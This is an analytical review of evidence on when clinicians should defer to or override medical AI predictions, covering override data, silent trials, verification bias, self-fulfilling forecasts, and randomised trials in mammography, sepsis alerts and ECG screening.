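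Hospitals can easily record how often staff override a system, but the override rate alone does not show whether they were right to. Suppose a system raises 100 alerts, of which 10 are correct, and staff override 90. They may have acted on the 10 correct alerts and dismissed all the false ones, or they may have dismissed all 10 correct alerts and acted on 10 false ones.

Even knowing which alerts were correct isn't enough to judge whether clinicians should have acted on them. A cardiologist who ignores a flag from the ECG software will usually be right that the patient doesn't have the condition, but she should still have ordered the scan. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) add in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that clinicians often follow part of a recommendation, or respond to a wrong one by ordering a useful test. Records that only mark recommendations as "accepted" or "overridden"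 don't capture either response.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examined 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, read by 389 radiologists in routine care while a large health system introduced an AI tool. Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it reported no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. They rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and 12% in the second. The drop could mean that they learned when the tool was reliable or that they stopped checking it.

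Radiologists who agreed with the AI at the same rate also differed in how often they inspected its alerts, which the software recorded when they moved the cursor over one. Those who inspected 8% of alerts and those who inspected 45% both agreed with 81% of the AI's flags, while those in between agreed with 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues think the radiologists who inspected the fewest alerts were bypassing the tool, while those who inspected the most were examining its flags closely.

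Later scans provide only weak evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan the AI had assessed, 1,375 (3.8%) had another within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI did not report, a radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or the clot may have dissolved with treatment. When a radiologist had dismissed a clot flagged by the AI, the same disagreement did not recur on any follow-up scan, but that doesn't show who had been right the first time. Patients who have another scan within a month are also unlikely to be typical.

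Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags and others almost none. If they saw similar patients, both habits can't be right, but the rejection rates don't show which one is wrong. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists to compare patient outcomes. A hospital could get an answer sooner by having specialists reread a sample of the overridden scans without knowing what the AI or the first radiologist concluded.

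Clinicians may know something useful even if they override too often. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes a test for this, which checks whether physicians' decisions still track outcomes among patients whose recorded data look alike. If they do, the physicians are using information that the record lacks, perhaps from talking to the patient, and an algorithm trained on the record can't supply it. The paper concludes that accuracy alone doesn't justify automation, because physicians can add information even where a screening tool is arguably more accurate than they are. A hospital whose physicians have such information would do better to include it in the decision than to let them overrule the tool whenever they like.

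### Human and model against the model alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. At least 20 were in medicine, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). People working with AI did better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. The review's finding is weaker because the teams may have done as well as the AI.

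The pattern matches the break-even rule's prediction, but the pooled result averages over particular ways of working together, so it doesn't show that every arrangement must do worse. Changing the design can narrow the gap.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested such a change in the trial where 70 physicians gave their opinion before or after the AI's. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to assess each of six written cases itself, then compare its view with the physician's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. The table gives average scores for diagnostic reasoning.

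| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physicians first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract's figure of 90% for the AI alone is the median of 89.5%, rounded up. Neither group of physicians differed significantly from the AI, but this is weak evidence that they performed equally well, because the AI's score is based on 30 answers to six cases. The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later received the AI's opinion, so part of their seven-point gain could come from reconsidering the case.

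In the earlier trial, which used the same cases and scoring, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Everett and colleagues credit the new design for closing most of this gap. They may be right, but the participants also differed. In the earlier trial, 32% had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one.

Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps than those who answered first, although overall scores did not differ significantly. This weakens the case for always having clinicians answer first, because answering first may make them slower to abandon a wrong answer. Among those who answered first, seeing the AI's opinion raised the score on final diagnoses and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

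Physicians sometimes revise their first answers. In Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and answered four questions. At first, only 12% chose the correct treatment, which was to give full-dose aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. After the physicians saw GPT-4's advice, their average accuracy over the four questions rose by 18 points. No group reconsidered its answers without the AI, so the trial can't separate the effect of the advice from that of reconsidering. Goh and colleagues also found that later versions of ChatGPT sometimes gave the wrong answer to the emergency question. A physician who had learned to defer to ChatGPT on this question would then have followed bad advice without any warning that its answers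 had changed.

### The argument for removing the physician

The August 2026 *JAMA* essay by Ezekiel Emanuel (a bioethicist and former White House adviser), Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla goes further than any of these studies. Its opening, which Khosla Ventures reprinted as *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, claims that physicians who review the work of an AI that outperforms them will probably make care worse. It also argues that AI's lead will widen, because AI is improving while physicians who rely on it lose skills.

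A paper described in Medical Economics predicts that AI will be ready to work without physicians in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. The problem it identifies, according to Medical Economics, is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which the paper says is strongest among highly trained experts. The Barrett's study fits this description. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment fit it less well, because they did adjust their assessments towards the AI's, but made mistakes when combining its evidence with their own.

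The claim that a better AI does best alone is too general. In a simulation using tuberculosis data from Dhaka, the CoDoC router improved three models by handing some X-rays to less accurate radiologists. Although only a simulation, it shows that a less accurate reader can help a more accurate model when something indicates which cases to hand over. The essay has a stronger case against the usual arrangement, in which a physician sees every recommendation and can overrule any of them. The ear and Barrett's studies both suggest that physicians then overrule some correct recommendations.

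Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who co-wrote the essay, have a direct financial interest in its conclusion. Neal runs Curai Health, an AI primary-care company, and Vinod has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel is a partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, according to *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece in The Medical Republic. The American Medical Association (AMA), which opposes the essay, represents physicians, whose work is in question. These interests are a reason to check how each side chose its evidence, but not to dismiss either argument.

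John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objected that some of the studies the essay cites are simulations and others contradict its conclusion, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). He pointed to a study in which most people struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, he also questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. It may not, but that doesn't show that a physician should overrule the test.

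*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply by Emanuel and Baker-Butler to the chatbot objection. They point out that participants in the chatbot study described somebody else's symptoms and might describe "the worst headache" of a patient's life as just a bad one. This is a fair criticism, although real patients leave things out too.

They also cite a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients online and then recommended treatment. Physicians could see the AI's recommendations, and their own were still worse. This is better evidence than written cases, because the AI collected the facts itself. But some of the physicians may have overlooked the AI's advice rather than rejected it. Wachter, a physician whose book on medical AI the essay disputes, accepts that AI often does better when somebody has already assembled the facts, and that doctors may sometimes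 get in the way. But he thinks the essay undervalues what else doctors do for patients.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji bases his objection on decades of work to improve hospital quality. Hospitals have often raised their scores on a measurable step, such as following a guideline, without making patients healthier. Most of the essay's evidence concerns such steps. Ranji cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where AI improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

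His objection applies equally to the AMA's position. Physicians catch some of the AI's errors, but they also reject correct advice, so the errors they catch are not enough evidence that their review protects patients. Testing whether it does would require a trial in which some patients receive the AI's recommendation directly and others receive it only after a physician has approved or changed it.

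## Prospective studies without randomisation

A prospective study records a model's prediction before anyone knows the answer, then follows the patient to find out. It can show how often the model is right in everyday care, including when the clinician disagrees with it. Without randomisation, it provides much weaker evidence about whether using the model helps patients.

### Choosing a standard that a model can exceed

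A study that treats experts' answers as the truth can't show that a model is more accurate than they are, and the benchmarks based on physicians' judgement had the same problem. In *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent*, HemaGuide recommended treatment for blood-cancer patients the day before a tumour board, a meeting of specialists, discussed them. The board didn't see the recommendations, and its decisions matched them in 53 of 64 cases (82.8%), but the agreement rate doesn't show who was right in the other 11. This problem is common, and *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that 29 of 131 studies of software for reading eye images compared the software with people and used no other reference standard.

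A better test or the patient's later course can settle such disagreements, provided the outcome doesn't itself depend on an expert's opinion. *The silent trial* evaluated a model for hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, and counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery. But surgeons decide who has surgery, so the model could score well by predicting their decisions.

Later outcomes also can't settle most disagreements about treatment. Each of HemaGuide's 11 patients presumably got the treatment the board chose, so their survival wouldn't show how they would have done on the treatment HemaGuide recommended.

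### How a silent trial works

A silent trial at Stanford had an unusually good reference standard. Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, tested a model that predicts whether a genetic test covering over 200 genes will find a harmful mutation in a patient who has or may have blood cancer. The laboratory takes about three weeks to return the result, and neither the model nor the doctors can influence it. A trial like this has six steps:

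1. **Fix the model's version and threshold.** Otherwise nobody knows which system the results describe. Only 27% of the studies of eye software reported the version. Choosing the threshold after seeing the outcomes lets a team pick the most flattering one. In *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, a model's amber alert caught 20% of deteriorations and was right 45% of the time, while its red alert caught 14% and was right 60% of the time.
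2. **Run the model on live data, out of sight.** This often exposes faults in the data feed. The team behind *Development to implementation to evaluation* checked 25 patients and found that the record system had replaced missing vital signs with zeros in four of them. The model had classified these patients anyway.
3. **Record the clinicians' own answers.** Kim and colleagues emailed the haematologists who had ordered the tests and asked how likely a harmful mutation was. Another haematologist made estimates from the patients' charts.
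4. **Wait for the outcomes.** The team has to define these in advance and count all of them. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* corrects an earlier readmission rate of 9.7%, which covered only days 15 to 30. The rate for the whole 30 days was about one in five.
5. **Compare the model with the clinicians.** The comparison should cover disagreements and subgroups as well as overall accuracy.
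6. **Apply the conditions for going live.** A hospital should set these before it sees the results. For the ECG software, it might require a minimum sensitivity in patients under 40 and enough ultrasound appointments for everyone the software is likely to flag.

The Stanford model had an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.78 for the haematologists who ordered the tests and 0.72 for a haematologist who used only the charts. Kim and colleagues planned for 100 cases, enough to detect a difference between AUCs of 0.80 and 0.60 but not a smaller difference that might still matter. Both the model and the doctors tended to do worse with patients aged 67 or over.

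The model and the ordering doctors were on the same side of 50% in over 70% of cases. In the rest, Kim and colleagues showed the model's estimate to other haematologists, who changed their estimates only a fifth of the time and never crossed 50%. Averaging the doctor's and the model's probabilities seemed to work better, with a Brier score of 0.21 compared with 0.36 for the ordering doctors alone. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. The margins of error overlap, so this result is only suggestive.

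A review of the largest disagreements found that in some, the doctor had been overconfident or had overlooked part of the patient's history, and in others, the model lacked records from elsewhere that already reported a mutation. A doctor who has such a record has a good reason to override the model, but a strong feeling alone is not enough.

Some of the model's accuracy may also have come from what the doctors already suspected. One of its most useful inputs was a prescription for allopurinol, which doctors often give to patients with leukaemia or lymphoma.

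Silent trials can reveal a large drop in performance from earlier results. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language models that searches clinical notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. Its F1 score for current side effects was 0.92 on old notes, but 0.72 during three months of silent use on 884 new notes. The score for past side effects in the silent trial was 0.79. The silent-trial scores also covered the cause and certainty of each side effect, so part of the drop may come from the change of measure. The reference standard was human review, so the trial couldn't have shown that the system was better than the reviewers.

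Many silent trials report little that would help a clinician decide whether to defer. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them, published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was clinically true at the site. These trials have no formal guidelines. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), an international project called CANAIRI is developing some, and its leader wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool.

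### Who gets the test

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a model flags 80 of the ill patients and 90 healthy ones. If the hospital tests only the 170 flagged patients, it will miss the other 20 who are ill, and the model's sensitivity will appear to be 100% when it is really 80%. This error is called verification bias, and it arises when the prediction affects who gets the reference test. The hospital can still correctly measure the share of flagged patients who are ill (80 of 170, or 47%), because all of them were tested.

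The hospital could test a random sample of the other 830 patients, 20 of whom are ill. A sample of 83 would contain two ill patients on average, but about one in eight such samples would contain none, and the hospital would again conclude that the model misses no ill patients.

In a silent trial, doctors don't see the model's flags, so they test only the patients they suspect themselves. This can make a model look worse than the doctors when it is better. Suppose that of 100 ill patients, the doctors suspect 70 and the model flags 80, with 60 in both groups. If only the 70 are tested and diagnosed, the doctors appear to have caught every case and the model only 60 of 70, although the model flagged 10 more ill patients than the doctors suspected.

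| Ill patients | True number | Number the hospital discovers |
|---|---|---|
| Model and doctors both suspect illness | 60 | 60 |
| Only the model does | 20 | 0 |
| Only the doctors do | 10 | 10 |
| Neither does | 10 | 0 |
| Model's sensitivity | 80% | 86% |
| Doctors' sensitivity | 70% | 100% |

The hospital records false alarms for the 20 patients whose illness only the model detected. These are the patients whom deference would have helped most. If their illness becomes apparent within a few months, a long enough follow-up will correct the record. If it does not, correcting the record requires offering a test to the patients whom the model flagged and the doctors cleared.

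A study can also include only patients who have had the reference test, but then its results apply only to similar patients. Kim and colleagues had results only for patients whose haematologist had ordered the genetic test. A hospital that wanted to use the model to find patients whom doctors had not thought to test would need new evidence.

### Predictions that change the outcome

Suppose a model predicts that a patient will die, her doctors withdraw treatment, and she dies. The record shows a correct prediction, even if she would have survived with treatment.

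van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give an example with radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects, so it reserves radiotherapy for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a worse outlook, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

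With invented numbers, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind:

| | Six-month survivors, fast-growing | Six-month survivors, slow-growing | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 40 | 60 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 20 | 60 | 0.71 |

The hospital's new policy causes 20 patients to die within six months, while the model's AUC goes up. A hospital that monitored only accuracy would judge the policy a success.

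The opposite can happen when staff give extra treatment to high-risk patients. Suppose a complication affects 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients, and treatment guided by the model cuts the 40 to 15. The AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56, although 25 patients have avoided the complication. Calibration also gets worse, because the model still predicts a 40% risk for the high-risk patients. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting like this one, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has had no effect on outcomes, either because treatment didn't change or because it changed only for patients to whom it made no difference.

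This problem affects forecasts much more than detection. When the ECG software flags a weak heart and the patient has an ultrasound soon afterwards, the flag hasn't changed how well her heart pumps. But staff who act on a forecast of death or sepsis can change the outcome, so a clinician has much less reason to trust a model's good record if staff were acting on its forecasts at the time. A silent trial avoids this because nobody acts on the predictions, but it still measures only what happens under existing care, which was the problem with the pneumonia network and patients with asthma.

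### Sepsis alerts

The best-known cautionary example is the sepsis alert from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic records. Hundreds of hospitals had it before outsiders published a large test. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, and sepsis developed in 2,552 of them. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It flagged 6,971 stays, and only 12% of those flags were correct. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

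van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a result like this could also mean that alerts were preventing the outcome. That can't be most of the explanation here. For the model to have really detected half of all cases, alerts would have had to prevent about 870 cases of sepsis, more than the 843 that the model correctly flagged.

In 2022 Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Kamran and colleagues later studied the original version at Michigan (*NEJM AI*, 2024) and found that its AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than chance, when they counted only predictions made before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis. Much of its apparent predictive power had come from clinicians' own actions, as with allopurinol at Stanford. Deferring to such an alert would add almost nothing to the clinician's judgement.

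Results for TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University, were more encouraging. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) followed its use in five hospitals and analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

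All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares fast responses with slow or absent ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. A ward with too few nurses may be slow to confirm alerts and slow to give other care that keeps patients alive. Clinicians may also confirm the obvious cases first, and those could be easier to treat or more severe. Adjustment helps only with differences the hospital recorded. The study is decent evidence that clinicians should read these alerts, but weaker evidence that the alerts save lives.

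Researchers at the University of California San Diego later compared mortality among patients with sepsis before and after two emergency departments introduced another alert, COMPOSER. Mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points. This design avoids comparing attentive clinicians with inattentive ones, but anything else that changed over the same period could also have contributed to the fall.

### Mammography in Germany

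PRAIM is the largest of these studies. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. At 12 German screening sites, 119 radiologists chose when to use an AI system. The system labelled some mammograms as normal, and prompted radiologists to look again if they had cleared a mammogram it rated as highly suspicious.

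| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 260,739 | 202,355 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalls that found cancer | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Radiologists could have used it more often for certain kinds of mammogram, or those who used it most could have been better readers. The researchers adjusted for who read the images and for the AI's prediction, but other differences may remain. The Swedish MASAI trial avoids this problem by randomising women.

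The requests to look again are more direct evidence about deference. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the system's 3,959 requests, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, slightly less than the difference between the groups. The second reader would have caught some of these cancers anyway, and a radiologist who knows the software will prompt her may read less carefully the first time. Even so, many of these women probably benefited because a radiologist reconsidered.

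These figures don't show whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 2,882 requests, because few of those women would have had further tests. This verification bias also means that PRAIM shows how many cancers each group found but not how many it missed. Cancers that appear before the next screening round could give part of the answer.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system that questions patients by text and suggests diagnoses. At a primary-care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, 100 adults talked with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A physician watched each conversation and could stop it. The clinician who then saw the patient received the transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

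No physician had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, though with 100 conversations the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%. Eight weeks after the appointment, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output determined each patient's final diagnosis from their records. Among the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE had listed the right diagnosis first for 56%, in its top three for 75%, and anywhere on its list for 90%.

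These are good results for a conversation without an examination, but the reference standard was not independent of AMIE. A test had confirmed the diagnosis in only 46 patients. For the other 52, the final diagnosis was a clinician's judgement, often made after receiving AMIE's list, and AMIE tended to score higher in this group. Clinicians reported on 60 appointments and had read AMIE's material before 44. In 57% of those 44, they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. If AMIE suggested a plausible minor illness, the clinician agreed, and the patient got better without a test, AMIE would have counted as right even if the patient had had a different illness.

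Other doctors, who didn't know which answers came from AMIE, rated its diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly overall as the clinicians', but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had seen the patients in person or by video and could read AMIE's list first, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have done without it. It also can't show that AMIE is better than they are, because in half the cases a clinician's opinion was treated as the correct answer when scoring AMIE.

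The patients were a selected group who had to have a computer, speak English and have one main complaint that was neither a mental health problem nor an emergency. They were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients. Halfway through the study, the researchers replaced the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because of delays. They expected little loss of quality, but the accuracy figures average the results of two systems.

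The study had no comparison group without AMIE, so it can't show whether patients were better off with it. Brodeur and colleagues present the study as a test of feasibility and safety, and it succeeded as one.

### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a change in a model's performance after deployment. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* lists many possible causes, including new laboratory methods, imaging equipment, treatment protocols and ways of writing notes. During the Stanford trial, a software update renamed medications and the laboratory added genes to the test, but the model stayed accurate.

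Kelly, in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (2026), proposes that developers make testable promises about a model and that hospitals act when the model fails to meet one. A failure could be a statistically significant rise in calibration error since deployment. This rule is sensible for a model that detects existing disease. But the proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues implies that a successful forecasting model could fail the test because staff acted on its predictions and patients did better. The hospital should therefore investigate before it switches off a forecasting model.

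The first check could be of the model's inputs. If missing values have become more common or the patients are older, the model may be failing. If the inputs look the same but more of the high-risk patients now get treatment and fewer have the complication, the alerts may be working. Neither pattern is proof, because other changes in care can have the same effects.

Missed cases are especially hard to monitor. About one in 64 patients cleared by the ECG software had a weak heart, so a hospital that scanned 500 cleared patients a year would expect to find about eight. It would probably notice if the number doubled, but a rise to 11 could easily be due to chance. Detecting a moderate decline in the software's accuracy within a year would take thousands of scans, most of them on patients who don't need one.

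### Staged autonomy

Several proposals would let a model do more as evidence about it accumulates. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) describes three levels. At first the AI only watches for problems and raises alerts. Once it has proved reliable, it can recommend actions that a person reviews. With convincing evidence of safety, it can act by itself on a few clearly defined tasks, still under supervision. Hospitals can state, for each level, which predictions staff may act on without a further check.

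*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets a stricter order, in which software that helps choose heart-rhythm drugs would have to go through a silent trial, an early study with clinicians and then a randomised trial before routine use. According to Axios' *Future of Health Care*, Wachter and Emanuel, who disagree about whether AI should work without physicians, have joined Alon Bergman in calling for a licensing system for autonomous AI, similar to the one for doctors.

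Success at one level can be misleading about the next. While clinicians review every recommendation, patients' outcomes reflect the AI errors that reviewers miss and any errors that reviewers introduce. A hospital considering whether to remove the review therefore needs a disagreement table based on the AI's original recommendations. Each new version of the model also weakens the evidence from the last one. If a screening programme needs two years of follow-up to count missed cancers and the vendor updates the software every six months, the results will always describe a version that the hospital no longer uses.

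## Randomised trials of AI predictions in care

A randomised trial of a medical model tests a policy for using its predictions. The trial assigns patients or clinicians to the policy at random, so the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. Any difference in outcomes therefore includes the effect of how staff responded to the predictions. An accurate model can fail to improve outcomes because doctors ignore it, or because the patients it flags would have received the right treatment anyway.

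### Breast screening in Sweden

In PRAIM, the German mammography study, radiologists chose when to use the AI. MASAI, a Swedish trial, instead randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. After their mammograms, they were assigned either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a reading supported by an AI program called Transpara. Only 172 women opted out.

In the MASAI trial, Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The readers saw the score from the start, and for scores of 8 or more they could switch on marks around suspicious spots after first looking without them. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain that they wanted the scores to influence the readers, an effect most designers try to prevent.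 A radiologist who knows that cancer is rare among low scores should raise fewer false alarms there, and one who knows it is common among high scores should miss fewer cancers.

The table combines the final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (*Lancet*, January 2026), earlier figures from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), and counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

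| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers.

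The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. On the day of screening, researchers can't count the cancers that every reader missed, because women whose mammograms look normal don't have biopsies. Two years later, many of those cancers have caused symptoms and appear in the cancer registry. This count doesn't depend on any reader's opinion, so it can reveal errors that the radiologists and the AI shared.

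Some interval cancers are new, and no reader could have found them. In earlier studies, only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. A randomised trial doesn't need to separate missed cancers from new ones, because new cancers should be about equally common in both groups.

Lång and colleagues also cite retrospective studies in which the same version of Transpara gave its top score to 45% of the women who later had an interval cancer. That is well above the share with highly suspicious signs, so the program may be detecting something that radiologists can't see. If so, part of that ability probably went unused in MASAI, because radiologists could still clear a woman with a high score if they found nothing on her mammogram.

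### Not much worse, or better

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new policy is worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, partly because the AI would save so much work. The AI policy would pass if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two interval cancer rates was below 1.2. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI policy narrowly passed.

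The difference between 82 and 93 interval cancers could easily be due to chance (P = 0.41), and the result is compatible with 35% fewer or 18% more. The trial therefore does not establish a reduction, although news reports often described one of 12%. If each group had had 88 interval cancers, the confidence interval would have run from about 0.74 to 1.34 and the policy would have failed the test.

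The evidence that AI support helped radiologists find cancer is much stronger, but the sensitivity figures are hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet 420 were diagnosed in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance may explain part of the gap, but much of the rest is probably cancers in the control group that were still undiagnosed when the two years ended. The control group's sensitivity is too high because it leaves these out. However, some of them might never have caused harm, and finding a harmless cancer raises the AI group's sensitivity while exposing the woman to needless treatment.

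The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Each group had three of the lowest-grade in situ cancers (those that haven't spread into surrounding tissue). But the AI group had 100 of the lowest-grade invasive cancers, compared with 67 in the other group. Later screening rounds should show how many of the 76 extra cancers the radiologists merely found earlier.

### Overrides within MASAI

Transpara also marked about 1% of mammograms as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled 38.9%. This shows only that radiologists used their freedom to override, though Hernström and colleagues say it shows how important it is that radiologists make the final decision. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 with this mark, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. The other 301 had no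 further tests at the time. If none of them had cancer, the radiologists spared 301 women a needless recall, but if 30 did, overriding was a serious mistake. A count of interval cancers among these women would give a minimum for the number who had cancer.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram and software alone never cleared or recalled a woman, so the trial did not test AI without a radiologist. Gommers told The ASCO Post that the study doesn't support replacing health-care professionals with AI. The trial also can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the marks. It used one make of mammography machine, one AI system and 16 radiologists at a single reading unit. Most of the radiologists were experienced and might resist a wrong score better than beginners would.

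### Alerts from heart tracings

Nobody can see a weak heart in an ECG, so trials of the ECG software test deference more directly. EAGLE, the first large trial, randomised 120 primary-care teams, which treated 22,641 adults at 45 American clinics and hospitals. Half of the teams got the software's results. When the software flagged a patient, the clinician received an email suggesting an ultrasound scan. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that clinicians received more emails if they neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason.

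*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trial in a Taiwanese hospital. The trial randomised 13,631 inpatients who were not under a cardiologist's care, and the doctors of patients in the alert group saw a warning on screen. Both trials counted an ejection fraction of 50% or less as low. The table covers only the patients whom the software flagged. In the control groups, it flagged patients without alerting anyone.

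| Flagged patients | EAGLE, alert | EAGLE, no alert | Taiwan, alert | Taiwan, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an ultrasound | 49.6% | 38.1% | 36.7% | 42.5% |
| New diagnosis of a weak heart | 19.5% | 14.5% | 12.6% | 8.6% |
| Diagnoses per 100 scans | 39 | 38 | 34 | 20 |

The last row for EAGLE is calculated from the two above it, on the assumption that every diagnosis came from a scan.

In EAGLE, clinicians scanned only half of the flagged patients, even after reminders. The alert raised the share scanned by 11.5 percentage points and the share diagnosed by 5 points, so the extra scans found disease about as often as those clinicians would have ordered anyway. These differences come from a few dozen patients, which makes the yield of the extra scans very uncertain, but there is no sign that it fell as clinicians scanned more patients. Many of the patients they did not scan may also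 have had weak hearts.

The absolute gain was small because the software flagged only 6% of patients. Mayo Clinic's press release *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice* reports five additional diagnoses per 1,000 patients screened. It also reports a 43% relative increase in diagnosis among flagged patients. That figure matches the increase in the odds of diagnosis, but the share of flagged patients who were diagnosed rose by about a third.

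In the Taiwanese trial, doctors who got alerts scanned slightly fewer flagged patients than doctors who didn't, yet found more disease. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the alerts prompted more consultations with cardiologists, who then chose the right patients to scan. Consultations did rise, from 23.5% to 29.3% of flagged patients. But the share of scans that found disease also rose among patients who never saw a cardiologist, from 18% to 32%, so consultations can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the alert made ward doctors look for breathlessness or swollen ankles before deciding whether to scan. An alert that leads to a better examination is useful even if the doctor doesn't simply defer to it.

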